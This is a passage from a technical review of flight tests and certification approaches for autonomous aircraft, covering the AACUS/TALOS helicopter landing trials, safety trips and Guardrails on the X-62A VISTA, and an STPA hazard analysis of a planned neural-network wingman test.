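The runway system exists only as a design, but the Autonomous Aerial Cargo/Utility System (AACUS) has flown on a helicopter. AACUS was a set of sensors and software for delivering supplies to US Marines. Aurora Flight Sciences developed it for the Office of Naval Research and installed it in a UH-1H "Huey". Its decision software, TALOS, mapped the ground in three dimensions with a lidar (a laser scanner), picked a landing spot and flew the landing. *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, by Costello, Jewell and Xu, analyses 21 AACUS flights. It describes the software as using rules that programmers wrote, not machine learning.

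The FAA required a helicopter aircraft commander on board for every flight. A commanding officer grants this naval qualification only to pilots whose decisions he or she trusts when things do not go as planned. The safety pilot had it and was also an experimental test pilot. He could disengage TALOS at any time and had final responsibility for the aircraft. A display showed him and the flight-test engineer the planned escape route for each approach.

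### Two series of flights

Naval aircraft go through two kinds of flight test. In developmental testing, trained test pilots check an aircraft against its contract, point by point. In operational testing, ordinary service crews judge whether it can do its job in realistic conditions, and their verdict is largely a matter of opinion. An aircraft can pass the developmental tests and fail the operational ones.

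Costello and colleagues applied this scheme to flights Aurora had made for other reasons, which were a contract demonstration with its rehearsals and follow-up, and a Marine exercise. They also chose the developmental pass mark themselves. To pass, TALOS had to make 25 autonomous landings without the safety pilot having to abort any approach because the software had violated a requirement.

| | Developmental | Operational |
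|---|---|---|
| Place | Quantico, Virginia | Twentynine Palms, California |
| Dates | 11 December 2017 to 24 January 2018 | 29 April to 23 May 2018 |
| Flights | 6 | 15 |
| Autonomous landings | 33 | 46 |
| Landing sites | Test team arranged the obstacles | Marines chose the sites |
| Standard | Contract requirements | Safety pilot's opinion |
| Aborts for safety reasons | 0 | 0 |

The flight-by-flight figures for California add up to 47 landings, not 46, but this doesn't affect the argument. A bigger limitation is that Costello and colleagues give no total for approaches, wave-offs (landings that the aircraft breaks off) or takeovers, so readers can't calculate a success rate from the number of landings. The zeros in the last row count only aborts for safety, and the safety pilot took control for other reasons on at least four flights.

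The operational series used realistic sites and cargo. On one early delivery, the helicopter brought Marines 520 pounds of water, petrol, meals and radio equipment, according to PR Newswire's *AACUS Makes First Operational Cargo Delivery to US Marines*. The crew was less realistic, because the same experimental test pilot flew on all 21 flights.

### What TALOS measured

Navy and Marine helicopter pilots assess an unprepared landing site with a checklist called SWEEP, which stands for size and slope, wind, elevation, escape route and power. Aurora had programmed only part of this checklist into TALOS.

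| Item | What TALOS did | Limit or condition in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Searched the lidar picture for a large enough clear area | A 10-metre landing circle, with a further 10 metres clear of obstacles |
| Obstacles (part of size) | Ruled out an ellipse of ground around each object | Contract: detect an 18-inch equipment case; software: reject objects 11 inches high |
| Slope | Made a rough approximation, much as a pilot would | Under 3 degrees; the UH-1 itself can land on 6 |
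| Wind | Estimated it from control inputs and drift over the ground | Estimate fixed at 50 feet above the ground |
| Elevation | Nothing | Negligible effect at the test sites |
| Escape route | Planned a path to a hold point from the sensor data | No site needed a complicated route |
| Power | Nothing | Test team kept a margin of more than 5 per cent |

Costello and colleagues give the 10 metres as a diameter in one passage and as a radius in another. They also put the total distance from obstacles at 20 metres, which fits a radius. If it is a radius, TALOS needed about 1,260 square metres free of obstacles, more than seven times the area that the UH-1's rotor sweeps. If it is a diameter, TALOS needed about four times the rotor's area. The margin is large either way, and it caused much of the trouble in California.

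TALOS stopped updating its wind estimate over the last 50 feet. Costello and Xu, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, warn that wind tends to shift greatly near the ground in a confined area, in ways a pilot may find hard to anticipate from above. Any change in the wind over those last 50 feet was therefore an unmeasured condition in the sense used earlier.

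People checked elevation and power, which are linked because engines lose performance as altitude increases. Every site and load in the tests left power to spare, so the landings provide no evidence about how the software would handle a heavy helicopter at a high site.

### An approach from request to touchdown

In *Autonomy Experimentation in an Operationally Relevant Scenario*, Jewell (2019) describes the person who requests the supplies as an operator who needs no specialised aviation background and only supervises.

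1. The user indicates a desired landing point, and TALOS evaluates a seven-sided area extending about 50 metres around it.
2. From roughly 200 feet above the ground, the lidar scans the area. The software colours its map green where the ground is safe, red for an object, orange for ground too close to an object, and blue or purple for ground that is too steep or rough. Other colours mark places where it has too little data to rule out an object of a given size.
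3. TALOS selects a valid spot and plans an escape route to a hold point. The crew sees the route before the approach begins.
4. The helicopter descends towards the spot and keeps scanning. The map becomes clearer with proximity, as a series from 410, 220 and 116 metres on flight 59F097 illustrates.
5. At 50 feet, TALOS fixes its wind estimate. It turns the nose into the wind before landing.
6. If the site stops meeting the requirements at any point before touchdown, the helicopter waves off automatically and flies the escape route to the hold point.

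The test team checked the wave-off by driving a golf cart into the landing zone during an approach. A patch of green on the map turned orange, and the helicopter broke off the approach. TALOS passed this test on five of the six developmental flights, and the other flight did not include it. Costello and colleagues do not say how high the helicopter was when the cart arrived. The height matters because a helicopter has far more room to wave off at 150 feet than at 15.

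Planning the escape route in advance saves time, but the helicopter has to be able to fly it. On flight 59F097 the helicopter escaped safely but strayed outside the planned route, because the plan did not match how the aircraft could manoeuvre. The researchers classed the mismatch as a "part 2" deficiency, which people can work around, rather than "part 1", which can prevent the mission or cause a major accident. That rating seems fair for the open sites in these tests, but it would be harder to defend for a site between buildings, because the software has checked for obstacles only along the planned route.

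### Turning the checklist into a box

Officials who certify naval aircraft usually want to know what a system will do under every condition, but nobody can tell them this about software that is free to choose. Costello and Xu therefore propose to certify what the software will not do. They turn SWEEP into a clearance envelope. The software may choose any landing spot inside the envelope, even one that nobody could have predicted. When it reaches an edge, it must revert to fixed behaviour, flying the escape route, returning to the starting point and looking for another site. If fuel falls to the reserve needed for a safe return, the aircraft goes home.

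For the H-60, another naval helicopter, the box consists of eight yes-or-no assessments:

- a landing circle 75 feet across
- a slope of no more than 5 degrees fore and aft and 2 degrees to either side
- no obstruction in the circle that would hinder a safe landing
- a headwind of 2 to 20 knots and a crosswind below 5
- a power margin of 10 per cent
- an elevation below 3,000 feet
- a valid route in
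- a valid escape route

Eight such answers can combine in 256 ways, and only one combination permits a landing. The software then has to keep checking until touchdown.

Their example is an empty football field at sea level in calm air. Everything between the two 15-yard lines is acceptable, so the software may land anywhere there, and officials don't need to know where. (Taken literally, the minimum headwind of 2 knots would rule out a landing in a dead calm, so the numbers need another look.)

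This is run-time assurance applied to a decision instead of a manoeuvre. The design exists only on paper. Aurora did not build TALOS to these eight assessments or fly it with the H-60 limits. Costello and Xu ran their logic through a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, and tried it on 11 imaginary sites. The logic accepted the one site that met every condition and rejected the other ten. They say this does not amount to formal verification.

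Four naval commanders with authority to qualify pilots agreed that the assessments were sufficient, provided the assumptions were valid. Those assumptions are the difficult part. One is that the software can "properly classify obstructions as threat or no threat", which is a large part of what pilots need judgement for. The California flights had already tested this assumption.

### Conditions nobody had programmed

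According to Costello and colleagues, the software lacked a pilot's judgement in handling unanticipated types of obstacle, compound malfunctions (several failures at once) and changing environmental conditions. Their flight record supports some of these claims much more strongly than others.

| Condition | Flight | Basis | Who noticed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert brush | 59F111 | Observed | Safety pilot | TALOS found a valid spot at only two of four sites |
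| Sandbags marking the landing point | 59F119 | Observed | Safety pilot | TALOS chose another spot; pilot took over and landed |
| Foliage at a water delivery | 59F125 | Observed | Safety pilot | Pilot disengaged TALOS and landed |
| Wind of 14 knots gusting to 19 | 59F101 | Observed | Safety pilot and test team | Less steady hover and landing, within limits |
| Dust hiding the ground completely | 59F120 | Observed | Safety pilot | Autonomous landing |
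| Changing cargo load | 59F096 | Landing observed, cause inferred | Safety pilot and test team | Skids touched down at different times |
| Compound malfunctions | None | Inferred | Nobody | None |

The evidence on obstacles is strong. At Quantico the obstacles were mostly equipment cases that the team had put there. At Twentynine Palms they were tumbleweeds, small shrubs and shoulder-high bushes. A qualified pilot knows that the rotor's downwash will blow a tumbleweed away, but TALOS ruled out the ground around anything 11 inches high. The sandbags are an even clearer case. Marines lay them out as standard practice to show a pilot where to land, and TALOS treated the marker as a reason to land elsewhere. (The researchers' table of flights omits 59F125. It records objections to size and obstructions under 59F124, so one of the numbers may be a slip.)

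In each of these cases the lidar correctly detected an object, but its measurements did not show whether the object was stiff or would blow away, or what it meant to the people who had put it there. That information would have made the site more acceptable, so the mistake led to a missed delivery rather than the loss of a helicopter. A site with a hidden danger, such as soft ground under a flat surface, would be a harder test, and the researchers report no such flight.

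The evidence on changing weather is mixed. Aurora and the Navy had feared that the lidar would not penetrate the dust a helicopter raises over desert, and that TALOS would wave off unnecessarily. But TALOS landed the helicopter in what the safety pilot considered a full brownout, when a human crew loses sight of the ground. It performed inconsistently on the gusty flight, but did nothing unsafe.

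There is no flight evidence on compound malfunctions. The analysis left out software resilience, and none of its flights involved several failures. In *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, Costello (2020) makes the related argument that as sensors degrade, the software's information about its surroundings eventually becomes too poor for sound decisions. His argument, which he supports with simulation, makes the concern about malfunctions reasonable, but the problem never arose in TALOS's flights.

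Whenever the safety pilot took over, he relied on what he could see and what he knew about the mission, without an alarm to prompt him. *Marines Get Resupply from Unmanned Helo During Exercise* (2018), a press account, described him as "just along for the ride", but its photograph dates from 14 May 2018, the day he took control because of the sandbags. He also had time to act, because problems from a poor choice of landing spot develop more slowly than the sudden failures in later cases, where takeover delay is critical.

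### Did the software lack judgement?

Costello and colleagues concluded that TALOS would have passed developmental testing but was "not effective or suitable" for the landing task in operational use. Senior naval officers who certify pilots saw the results and agreed unanimously that TALOS did not meet their standard, so the Navy would not have cleared it to fly the mission.

The data support the verdict on suitability. A helicopter that finds nowhere to land when a pilot would have landed is a poor way to get water to Marines who need it. The diagnosis "lacked judgement" is less precise, because it covers at least three different problems.

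Some failures came from thresholds. The researchers acknowledge that TALOS rejected usable sites because the demonstration contract called for a large safety buffer. A pilot ordered to apply the same buffer would have rejected those sites too.

Others happened because TALOS stopped searching once it found a valid landing spot. On flight 59F096, it chose one spot too close to a road and another too close to people on the ground, and the safety pilot disengaged it and moved the helicopter. The researchers recommend a cost function, a formula that scores valid spots so the software can pick the best one.

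In the remaining cases, TALOS lacked information. On flight 59F097, the safety pilot took over to land nearer a group of high-ranking Marine officers who were waiting to see the helicopter. A human pilot who didn't know about the visitors would have chosen the same landing site as TALOS.

Setting better thresholds and adding a scoring formula are ordinary engineering, but telling a thin bush from a small rock is harder. Raising the height limit would allow both. Costello and colleagues suggest using advanced sensors and a training set of images to tell them apart. That would probably involve a learned classifier, which could misread ordinary images as the runway network can.

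The benchmark is weak because the operational standard was one pilot's opinion, and he knew what the software had chosen when he judged it. No human crew flew the same approaches for comparison, although a committee of flight-test experts reviewed the data and drew the conclusions. Costello and Xu's definition of autonomy also biases the result somewhat against TALOS. They call a system autonomous only if it can respond to situations nobody programmed or anticipated. TALOS worked largely from fixed limits, so it was always likely to fall short.

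The box answers part of the objection because it requires the software only to make an acceptable landing or none at all, rather than the best landing. TALOS did well by that standard, and Costello and colleagues state that none of its decisions would have led to an unsafe condition. But the sample is small. If the 79 landings were independent and equally risky, a record of no failures would still be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 3.7 per cent, or one landing in 27. The count also excludes the spots where the pilot intervened.

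One remaining objection is that a box that is too small causes refusals, and without a pilot aboard nobody would have delivered the water on flight 59F125. A bigger worry is that the spots near the road and the ground personnel met every requirement, yet the pilot rejected them. The researchers describe these spots as not advantageous to the test, but landing too close to people sounds more like a safety matter, and SWEEP has no item for it. Engineers could easily add a minimum distance from people now that a pilot has noticed the need for one.

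### Work since 2018

These results come from a technology demonstrator whose software is now eight years old. AINonline's *Aurora Proves An Autonomous Huey Can Work; U.S. Marines Testing Next* (2017) reported that the Marines planned two years of trials at Twentynine Palms, starting in spring 2018. The analysis covers flights from less than a month of that period.

Costello and Xu's 2023 paper, *Using a run time assurance approach for certifying autonomy within naval aviation*, extends the box from the helicopter to aerial refuelling, in which an aircraft pushes a probe into a basket trailing behind a tanker. There are still no flight data. A monitor tracks the tip of the probe and predicts where it is about to go, so it can send the aircraft back to a position 5 to 20 feet behind the basket before the tip leaves the box. The paper lists emergencies, hardware malfunctions, sensor limitations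 and cyber intrusion as cases that still need evaluation before the fleet could use the method. Malfunctions, a gap in the AACUS flights, were therefore still unresolved five years later.

Other groups have continued work on autonomous helicopters outside AACUS. In *Close Enough for Comfort*, Gowanlock, Syed and Moshchensky (2025) studied landing at unprepared sites without hovering first, using the AASCEND system of Canada's National Research Council. They proposed criteria for judging such landings and derived requirements for the equipment that evaluates the site, but tested the method only in simulation. In *Enabling Autonomy (Presentation Only)*, Arterburn, Polycarpe and Ott (2026) report that development continues on Sikorsky's S-70 and the Army's UH-60Mx, using a wide range of sensors, for helicopters that can fly with or without a crew.

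## Machine-learned agents flying the X-62A: automatic limits and safety pilots

AACUS relied on rules that programmers had written. Machine-learned programs called agents have flown combat manoeuvres on the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Developers train an agent by running it through very many simulated fights and rewarding good results. As with the runway network, engineers can't trace the agent's behaviour to particular lines of code.

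The X-62A suited this work because it already had protection against a bad controller. Computers on the aircraft, also called VISTA (Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft), can make it handle like a different aircraft. The US Air Force Test Pilot School has long used it to let trainees evaluate unstable or unpredictable designs in relative safety, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft*. An upgrade completed in 2022 let agents send commands to this simulation system. Calspan, a company that supports the jet's operation, dates the first flight with the updated software to 20 September 2022. The upgrade did not change the aircraft's safety systems, and a safety pilot is always aboard to disengage whatever is under test.

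### From simulated opponents to live aircraft

| Dates | Programme | Flights | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 December 2022 | Air Combat Evolution (ACE) and a parallel Air Force programme | 12 | Combat against simulated aircraft |
| December 2022 to September 2023 | ACE | 21 | Simulated opponents, then a crewed F-16 |
| 2 May 2024 | Flight with the Secretary of the Air Force aboard | 1 | Parts of a dogfight |
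| Autumn 2025 | Have Remy | About 6 | Evading simulated missiles |
| April 2026 | HAVE HEAT | 8 | Intercepting a crewed T-38 jet |

The first two rows overlap, so adding them would count some flights twice. ACE is a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, its agents fought simulated opponents at close range in December 2022, while the other programme's agents fought beyond visual range. Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy, Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) gives the time under an agent's control as more than 17 hours.

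Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reported for the Air Force that the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 ACE flights. The work ended with dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. This is probably their closing speed, in which case two aircraft 2,000 feet apart on a collision course would have 1.1 seconds before impact.

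Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* gives a different account, reporting 21 flights before the dogfights began and a speed of Mach 2. The military has classified the results of the dogfights.

The Have Remy project tested whether agents trained in simplified, randomly varied simulations could fly a real jet. Aerospace America reported that the crew took off manually, chose a scenario and one of at least five agents on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent flew until it dodged a simulated missile, was hit by it or exceeded safety parameters, and then the crew took over. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) made the project public in February 2026 and reports more than 100 test points.

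Two months later, HAVE HEAT connected an agent to a real infrared sensor. The agent completed 27 intercepts of the T-38, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026).

### How a safety trip works

The X-62A's main automatic protection is a system of "safety trips". The Air Current reported that the system was first proven in the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. Published accounts don't list them all. The limits evidently include load factor, the g that the aircraft and crew experience, because a team working on the jet in 2024 limited g partly to avoid safety trips. They probably also include attitude and speed.

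A trip during a learned manoeuvre goes roughly as follows.

1. The agent commands a manoeuvre, such as a hard pull. The simulation system converts the command into movements of the control surfaces.
2. The trip system compares the aircraft's state with its limits. It acts when the aircraft approaches a limit, which leaves some room for recovery.
3. The system disengages the agent without waiting for a pilot to press anything.
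4. The jet returns to ordinary F-16 handling, a step that *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes in its analysis of a planned test, and the system stabilises it.
5. The safety pilot has control. The crew can repeat the test point, load another agent or go home.

Steps 3 to 5 combine an abort with a takeover, and the test terminates only if the crew decides to end it.

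The recovery isn't instantaneous. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and a safety pilot for ACE, told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially". A jet in a 30-degree dive at 400 knots loses about 340 feet every second until its nose comes up. None of the published accounts gives the duration of the sequence. Recovery takes longer if the safety pilot has to notice the problem and disengage the agent himself.

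### Changing an agent within hours

Engineers who change flight-critical software normally have to show again that the aircraft is safe. The safety argument for the X-62A relies on the trips to disengage the agent before its commands endanger the jet, so the agent itself doesn't have to be safe. The argument still holds for a new agent as long as that agent cannot alter the trip system, sends its commands through the same interface and flies within the same test envelope.

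Gray said the school rated all of these tests "low risk", meaning a test point carried no more risk than normal F-16 flying. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that engineers switched agents in minutes, and that one team could update an agent using flight data and fly it again within hours "without encountering airworthiness or safety issues".

That wording doesn't rule out a review of the new versions. The teams presumably didn't repeat a full airworthiness review for each update, since one would hardly fit into a few hours, but they may well have made shorter checks. *Autonomy for the World*, by the ACE developer Shield AI, describes testing agents in simulation and then on aircraft hardware before flying them.

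Permission to fly an agent on this one jet is also much narrower than approval for service. According to TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, Colonel James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, said in a DARPA video that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify learned agents in flight-critical systems.

The argument also assumes that the trips cover every way an agent could cause an accident. This is nearly true when the opponent exists only in software, because the main dangers are then overstressing the jet, losing control and hitting the ground. The assumption is much less convincing when a crewed F-16 is flying nearby.

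### Limits on the aircraft and rules about other aircraft

A load-factor trip needs only measurements of the X-62A itself, and the remedy is simply to stop the manoeuvre. Keeping a safe distance from another aircraft is harder because it requires knowing where that aircraft is and predicting what its pilot will do. Stopping the manoeuvre may also not be enough, since a stabilised jet may still be on a collision course.

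Shield AI gives two of the "knock it off" criteria for the dogfights. The jet had to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from any other aircraft. The table below shows which claims about enforcement the published accounts support.

| Condition | Automatic enforcement during agent flights | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor and other limits on the jet's own motion | Safety trips | Agent's training; safety pilot |
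| Minimum altitude of 10,000 feet | Possible with onboard data, but not clearly documented | Agent's training; "knock it off" call |
| At least 1,000 feet from other aircraft | Not clearly documented | Agent's training; judgement of both crews |
| Closing too fast for a gun attack | None reported | Pilots' judgement, later added to the agent's training |

To apply the separation rule, a pilot has to judge beforehand how far apart the two flight paths will pass. At a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, the gap shrinks from 2,000 feet to 1,000 in less than 0.6 seconds, so a pilot who waited until the aircraft were 1,000 feet apart would be too late. Rules about forbidden approaches also depend on geometry and intent, which measurements of the X-62A's own motion cannot capture.

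Sources disagree about what the safety trips cover. TWZ says they include code that helps avoid collisions and prevents unauthorised use of weapons. The Air Current, which interviewed Gray, describes only a system that keeps the aircraft within its own operating envelope. The 2022 analysis of a planned VISTA test supports the narrower description, because in that plan a separate automatic function handles collision avoidance and a safety pilot watches the other aircraft. Some F-16s carry an automatic collision avoidance system, and VISTA was used to help develop one, but it is unclear from the accounts of the 2023 dogfights whether any such system was active.

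If it wasn't, the teams relied on the agent's behaviour, the build-up and the pilots to prevent a collision. Valpiani told reporters that live engagements began only after simulations had shown them to be routinely safe, so the team did need evidence about the agent itself. He also called dogfighting inherently very dangerous and cited dozens of mid-air collisions among crewed F-16s and F/A-18s over the previous few decades. A standard of "no more risk than normal F-16 flying" is therefore less reassuring for dogfights than it sounds.

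An earlier agent won all five of its simulated fights against a human pilot, but The Washington Times (2024) reported that its developers had not yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. Early simulations also did not account for the possibility that overloading the aircraft could break it. ACE added structural limits before the live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

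### Differences between simulation and flight

In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the ACE programme manager reported that the December 2022 flights had no major issues but showed "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA did not say what the differences were or how large they were. In an example from Shield AI, pilots on early flights found that the agent closed too aggressively when lining up a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance, and engineers built it into the training. The company reports immediate improvements in precision and safety but gives no figures.

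The pilots found this problem by watching the agent, and the account mentions no safety trip. The jet could stay well within its load and speed limits while approaching another aircraft in a way that made the pilots uncomfortable.

Something similar happened during Have Remy. The agents mostly flew recognisable evasive manoeuvres, such as rolling 180 degrees and pulling. But once, when the crew expected the jet to bank left and pull, the agent banked right and pushed the nose away, producing negative g that lifted the crew in their seats. First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer aboard one of the flights, told Aerospace America that the experience was "extremely nauseating". The manoeuvre was not necessarily unsafe, and the report doesn't mention a trip. Three participants agreed that the agents had transferred successfully from simulation to flight.

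Lockheed Martin also used the flights to test algorithms that check whether an agent behaves in the air as it did in simulation. An agent's behaviour may change before the aircraft reaches any limit, so such a check could reveal an unusual condition early. However, it would miss cases in which the agent behaves as it did in simulation but the situation requires different behaviour. The company has published no detection rates or false alarm rates.

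### What a record without pilot intervention supports

According to Kohler's 2024 account, no test pilot needed to use the safety switch in any of the dogfights. The programme manager said that pilots never had to take control from the agents in the earlier flights either. A speaker in DARPA's video, quoted by TWZ, said that nobody had recorded a violation of the training rules. Hatch and Kozaitis reported in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* that neither Secretary Frank Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls during Kendall's May 2024 flight.

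None of these accounts gives the number of safety trips. A trip disengages the agent automatically, so a flight could include several without giving the test pilots a reason to use the safety switch. In Have Remy, every run was planned to end with a crew takeover, but there is no published count of runs that ended because the agent exceeded safety parameters. Without these figures, nobody outside the programmes can calculate how often an agent reached a limit.

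The record shows that the test arrangement worked, in that several developers put unproven agents on a fighter, changed them repeatedly and flew them close to another crewed aircraft without a reported accident. It also provides evidence that the agents could fly the manoeuvres they were trained for, from starting conditions the teams chose.

The 21 ACE flights are weak statistical evidence about any one agent. Even if they had all used the same agent, been equally risky and involved no pilot takeovers, the result would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a takeover rate of up to 13 per cent per flight. The teams flew several agents and reprogrammed them almost daily, so even this rough calculation doesn't apply to the final version of any of them. Rapid updating helps engineers fix problems, but it also makes a trouble-free flight weaker evidence about later versions of the software.

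The tests also covered a narrow range of conditions. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force experimental test pilot, notes that the ACE teams worked with a fixed task and a fixed set of observations, and that VISTA had no real-world sensors and faced no uncooperative adversaries. HAVE HEAT has since supplied a real sensor.

A real sensor adds new ways to fail. For example, the infrared sensor could lock on to a second aircraft that has wandered into the area. The agent would then smoothly intercept the wrong jet, with normal load, speed and attitude, and reach no aircraft limit until perhaps the last moment. In the earlier notation, this is a hidden change in *z*. The crew might notice it by looking out of the window or hearing a radio call, but the safety trips would not detect it. Lockheed Martin reports 27 successful intercepts but does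 not say whether the tests included confusing targets or sensor faults.

### Letting users set tighter limits

The safety trips protect the aircraft, but a test team often wants narrower boundaries for a particular day, such as the edge of its airspace or a lower g limit. If these boundaries also triggered trips, reaching one would end the test point. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a system on the X-62A that gradually changes the pilot's commands near a limit so that the flight can continue. A human pilot, rather than a learned agent, flew all 14 test points on five flights in September 2024 and deliberately tried to break the limits.

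The system, called Guardrails, repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft started a backup manoeuvre immediately. For these tests, the manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. Let *h* be the smallest safety margin along the predicted path. The system then blends two commands:

*command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command*

*λ = e^(−β × max(0, h))*

The constant *β* determines how early the system intervenes. When *βh* is 3, the backup command's weight *λ* is 0.05, so the pilot has nearly full control. When *βh* is 1, *λ* is 0.37. At zero margin, the backup command completely replaces the pilot's. The team used a simpler method for g limits, capping the commanded g directly.

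Singletary and colleagues set a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a geofence (a boundary on the map) and a load range of 0.2 to 4 g. They report complete success, and the aircraft stayed within the altitude limits and the geofence. The commanded load also stayed within its limits, but the measured load overshot them by fractions of a g because the real jet's response was more complicated than in their model. Setting the command limits slightly inside the real ones would fix this.

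Near the altitude limits, the aircraft also bobbed gently up and down. When the pilot flew towards a limit, the system countered the input, then returned authority as the margin grew, and the cycle repeated. This was a mild, real example of the interaction hazard in the first section, where a controller and a monitor kept triggering each other. A stronger intervention could have reduced the motion, but the team preferred to leave the pilot more control.

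Some tests also produced rapid losses of speed, which Guardrails did not limit. In one run, Guardrails banked the jet to 75 degrees to follow the geofence. Holding altitude at that angle takes about 3.9 g, almost the whole permitted load, and hard turns slow the jet. A system can therefore keep an aircraft within every limit it has been given while worsening a quantity it does not limit. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). The trip system remains as a second layer of protection.

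In April 2026, a programme called HAVE HOLIDAYS tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to stop autonomous vehicles from breaking limits set by the user, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The same campaign put another company's agent on the jet. The Air Force has not published the limits, the number of interventions or the results, and Kohler doesn't say whether the rules used Guardrails.

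Rules for avoiding other aircraft are less developed. Singletary and colleagues leave them to future work, which would need a suitable evasive manoeuvre and the distance between the two jets as an input. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined collision avoidance with a geofence for a neural-network controller on a detailed model of the X-62A, but only in simulation.

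## A planned test of a neural-network wingman: finding hazards before flight

Published accounts of the X-62A dogfights do not make clear what, apart from the pilots, protected the two jets from a collision. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, the 2022 analysis mentioned in connection with those flights, examines a similar problem. Analysts from the Air Force Research Laboratory and partner organisations planned a test called Have Leash and searched the plan for hazards before anyone built the system. The test is hypothetical, and the study contains no flight results.

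In the plan, a piloted lead aircraft flies a set manoeuvre. A second aircraft, the wingman, starts some distance away. A neural network trained by trial and error in simulation then flies the wingman into formation, which pilots call a rejoin. The wingman is either the X-62A or a modified Learjet, with a safety pilot and a test engineer aboard. Staff in a control room select the test points and decide when to end a test.

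The analysts limit the plan to daylight, good visibility and a formation of two aircraft, with no hostile action. They assume that at least one of the lead pilot, the wingman's pilot and the ground crew will notice any exception to these conditions. They also assume that the pilots of both aircraft will respond by taking control and terminating the test. The second assumption depends on the first, because the pilots can respond only if someone notices the exception.

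### Losses, hazards and the control diagram

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from unacceptable outcomes, called losses, and works back to the commands that could cause them. The analysts first list the losses and then the hazards, which are system states that can lead to a loss in the wrong circumstances. They draw a diagram showing what each controller controls and what feedback it receives. For each command, they look for four kinds of unsafe control action. A controller may fail to give the command, give it when it is unsafe, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or apply it too long. Finally, they ask why each unsafe action might happen and write a requirement to prevent it.

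The Have Leash analysis lists five losses: death or injury, damage on the ground, damage to an aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure to achieve the mission's goals. Four of its six hazards are physical. An aircraft could get too close to another aircraft or the terrain, go out of control, leave its permitted airspace, or manoeuvre hard enough to injure the pilot or damage the structure. The other two are losing the recorded data and not carrying out the planned operations. A needless takeover also counts as unsafe, because a wasted flight is a loss. The analysts point out that repeating a flight exposes the pilots to more risk.

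The table below condenses their control diagram. The envelope monitor is the X-62A's safety-trip system or its Learjet equivalent.

| Controller | What it can command | Main feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Control room | Test points and the end of a test, by voice | Transmitted data; voice reports |
| Lead pilot | The lead aircraft; a stop to the test, by voice | Wingman's reported position; sometimes a view of it |
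| Test engineer | Network and filter on or off; geofence settings | Status of the onboard systems |
| Safety pilot | A takeover, then the wingman's controls | Instruments, system status and the view outside |
| Neural network | Desired pitch, roll, yaw and speed | Reported positions and motion of both aircraft |
| Collision and geofence filter | A corrected version of the network's command | The same reports, plus the network's command |
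| Envelope monitor | A switch to the safety pilot's controls | Wingman's state; the pilot's request to take over |

A selector passes either the filtered command or the safety pilot's command to the aircraft. The pilot's commands therefore bypass the filter, and automatic collision protection ends when the pilot takes over. The pilot's request to take over also goes through the envelope monitor, so manual takeover and the automatic trips share that component.

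### Four kinds of unsafe takeover

A takeover needs two signals, one that switches control to the pilot and one that carries the pilot's flying commands. For the flying commands, the study's table covers three of the four kinds but omits duration, so the last two rows below are illustrations based on the study's diagram.

| Kind of unsafe action | Possible cause | Result | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
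| Not given | A fault blocks the pilot's commands | The network keeps closing on the lead | Two to four redundant signal paths |
| Wrongly given | The pilot has lost sight of the lead or is impaired | The pilot steers towards the lead | Keep the lead in sight; check fitness before flight |
| Given too late | The pilot is distracted or has lost sight of the lead | The aircraft get too close | End the test if distracted or out of sight for too long |
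| Given too early | The pilot doesn't know the automatic limits well | A wasted test point | Brief the limits before every test |
| Stopped too soon | The pilot hands back control while the aircraft are still converging | The network resumes from a dangerous position | Check distance and closing speed first |
| Applied too long | The pilot keeps turning away from the lead | The wingman leaves its permitted airspace | Warn the pilot about the geofence during manual flight |

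The precaution against a late takeover is weak because it relies on a distracted pilot to notice the distraction. The test engineer could alert the pilot over the voice link already in the diagram. The study partly guards against a handback that comes too soon by requiring the interface to check, before a test point starts, that the wingman is far enough from the lead and the geofence.

Redundant paths for the pilot's flying commands don't help if the envelope monitor never signals the selector to switch. The analysts require the monitor to report its own faults and to default to pilot control when a fault occurs. This is sensible as long as the pilot can fly, but they also list loss of consciousness under high g among the scenarios that could lead to a hazard. One violent manoeuvre could in principle both incapacitate the pilot and trigger the monitor, which would then give control to a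 pilot unable to fly.

### Several people with the power to stop

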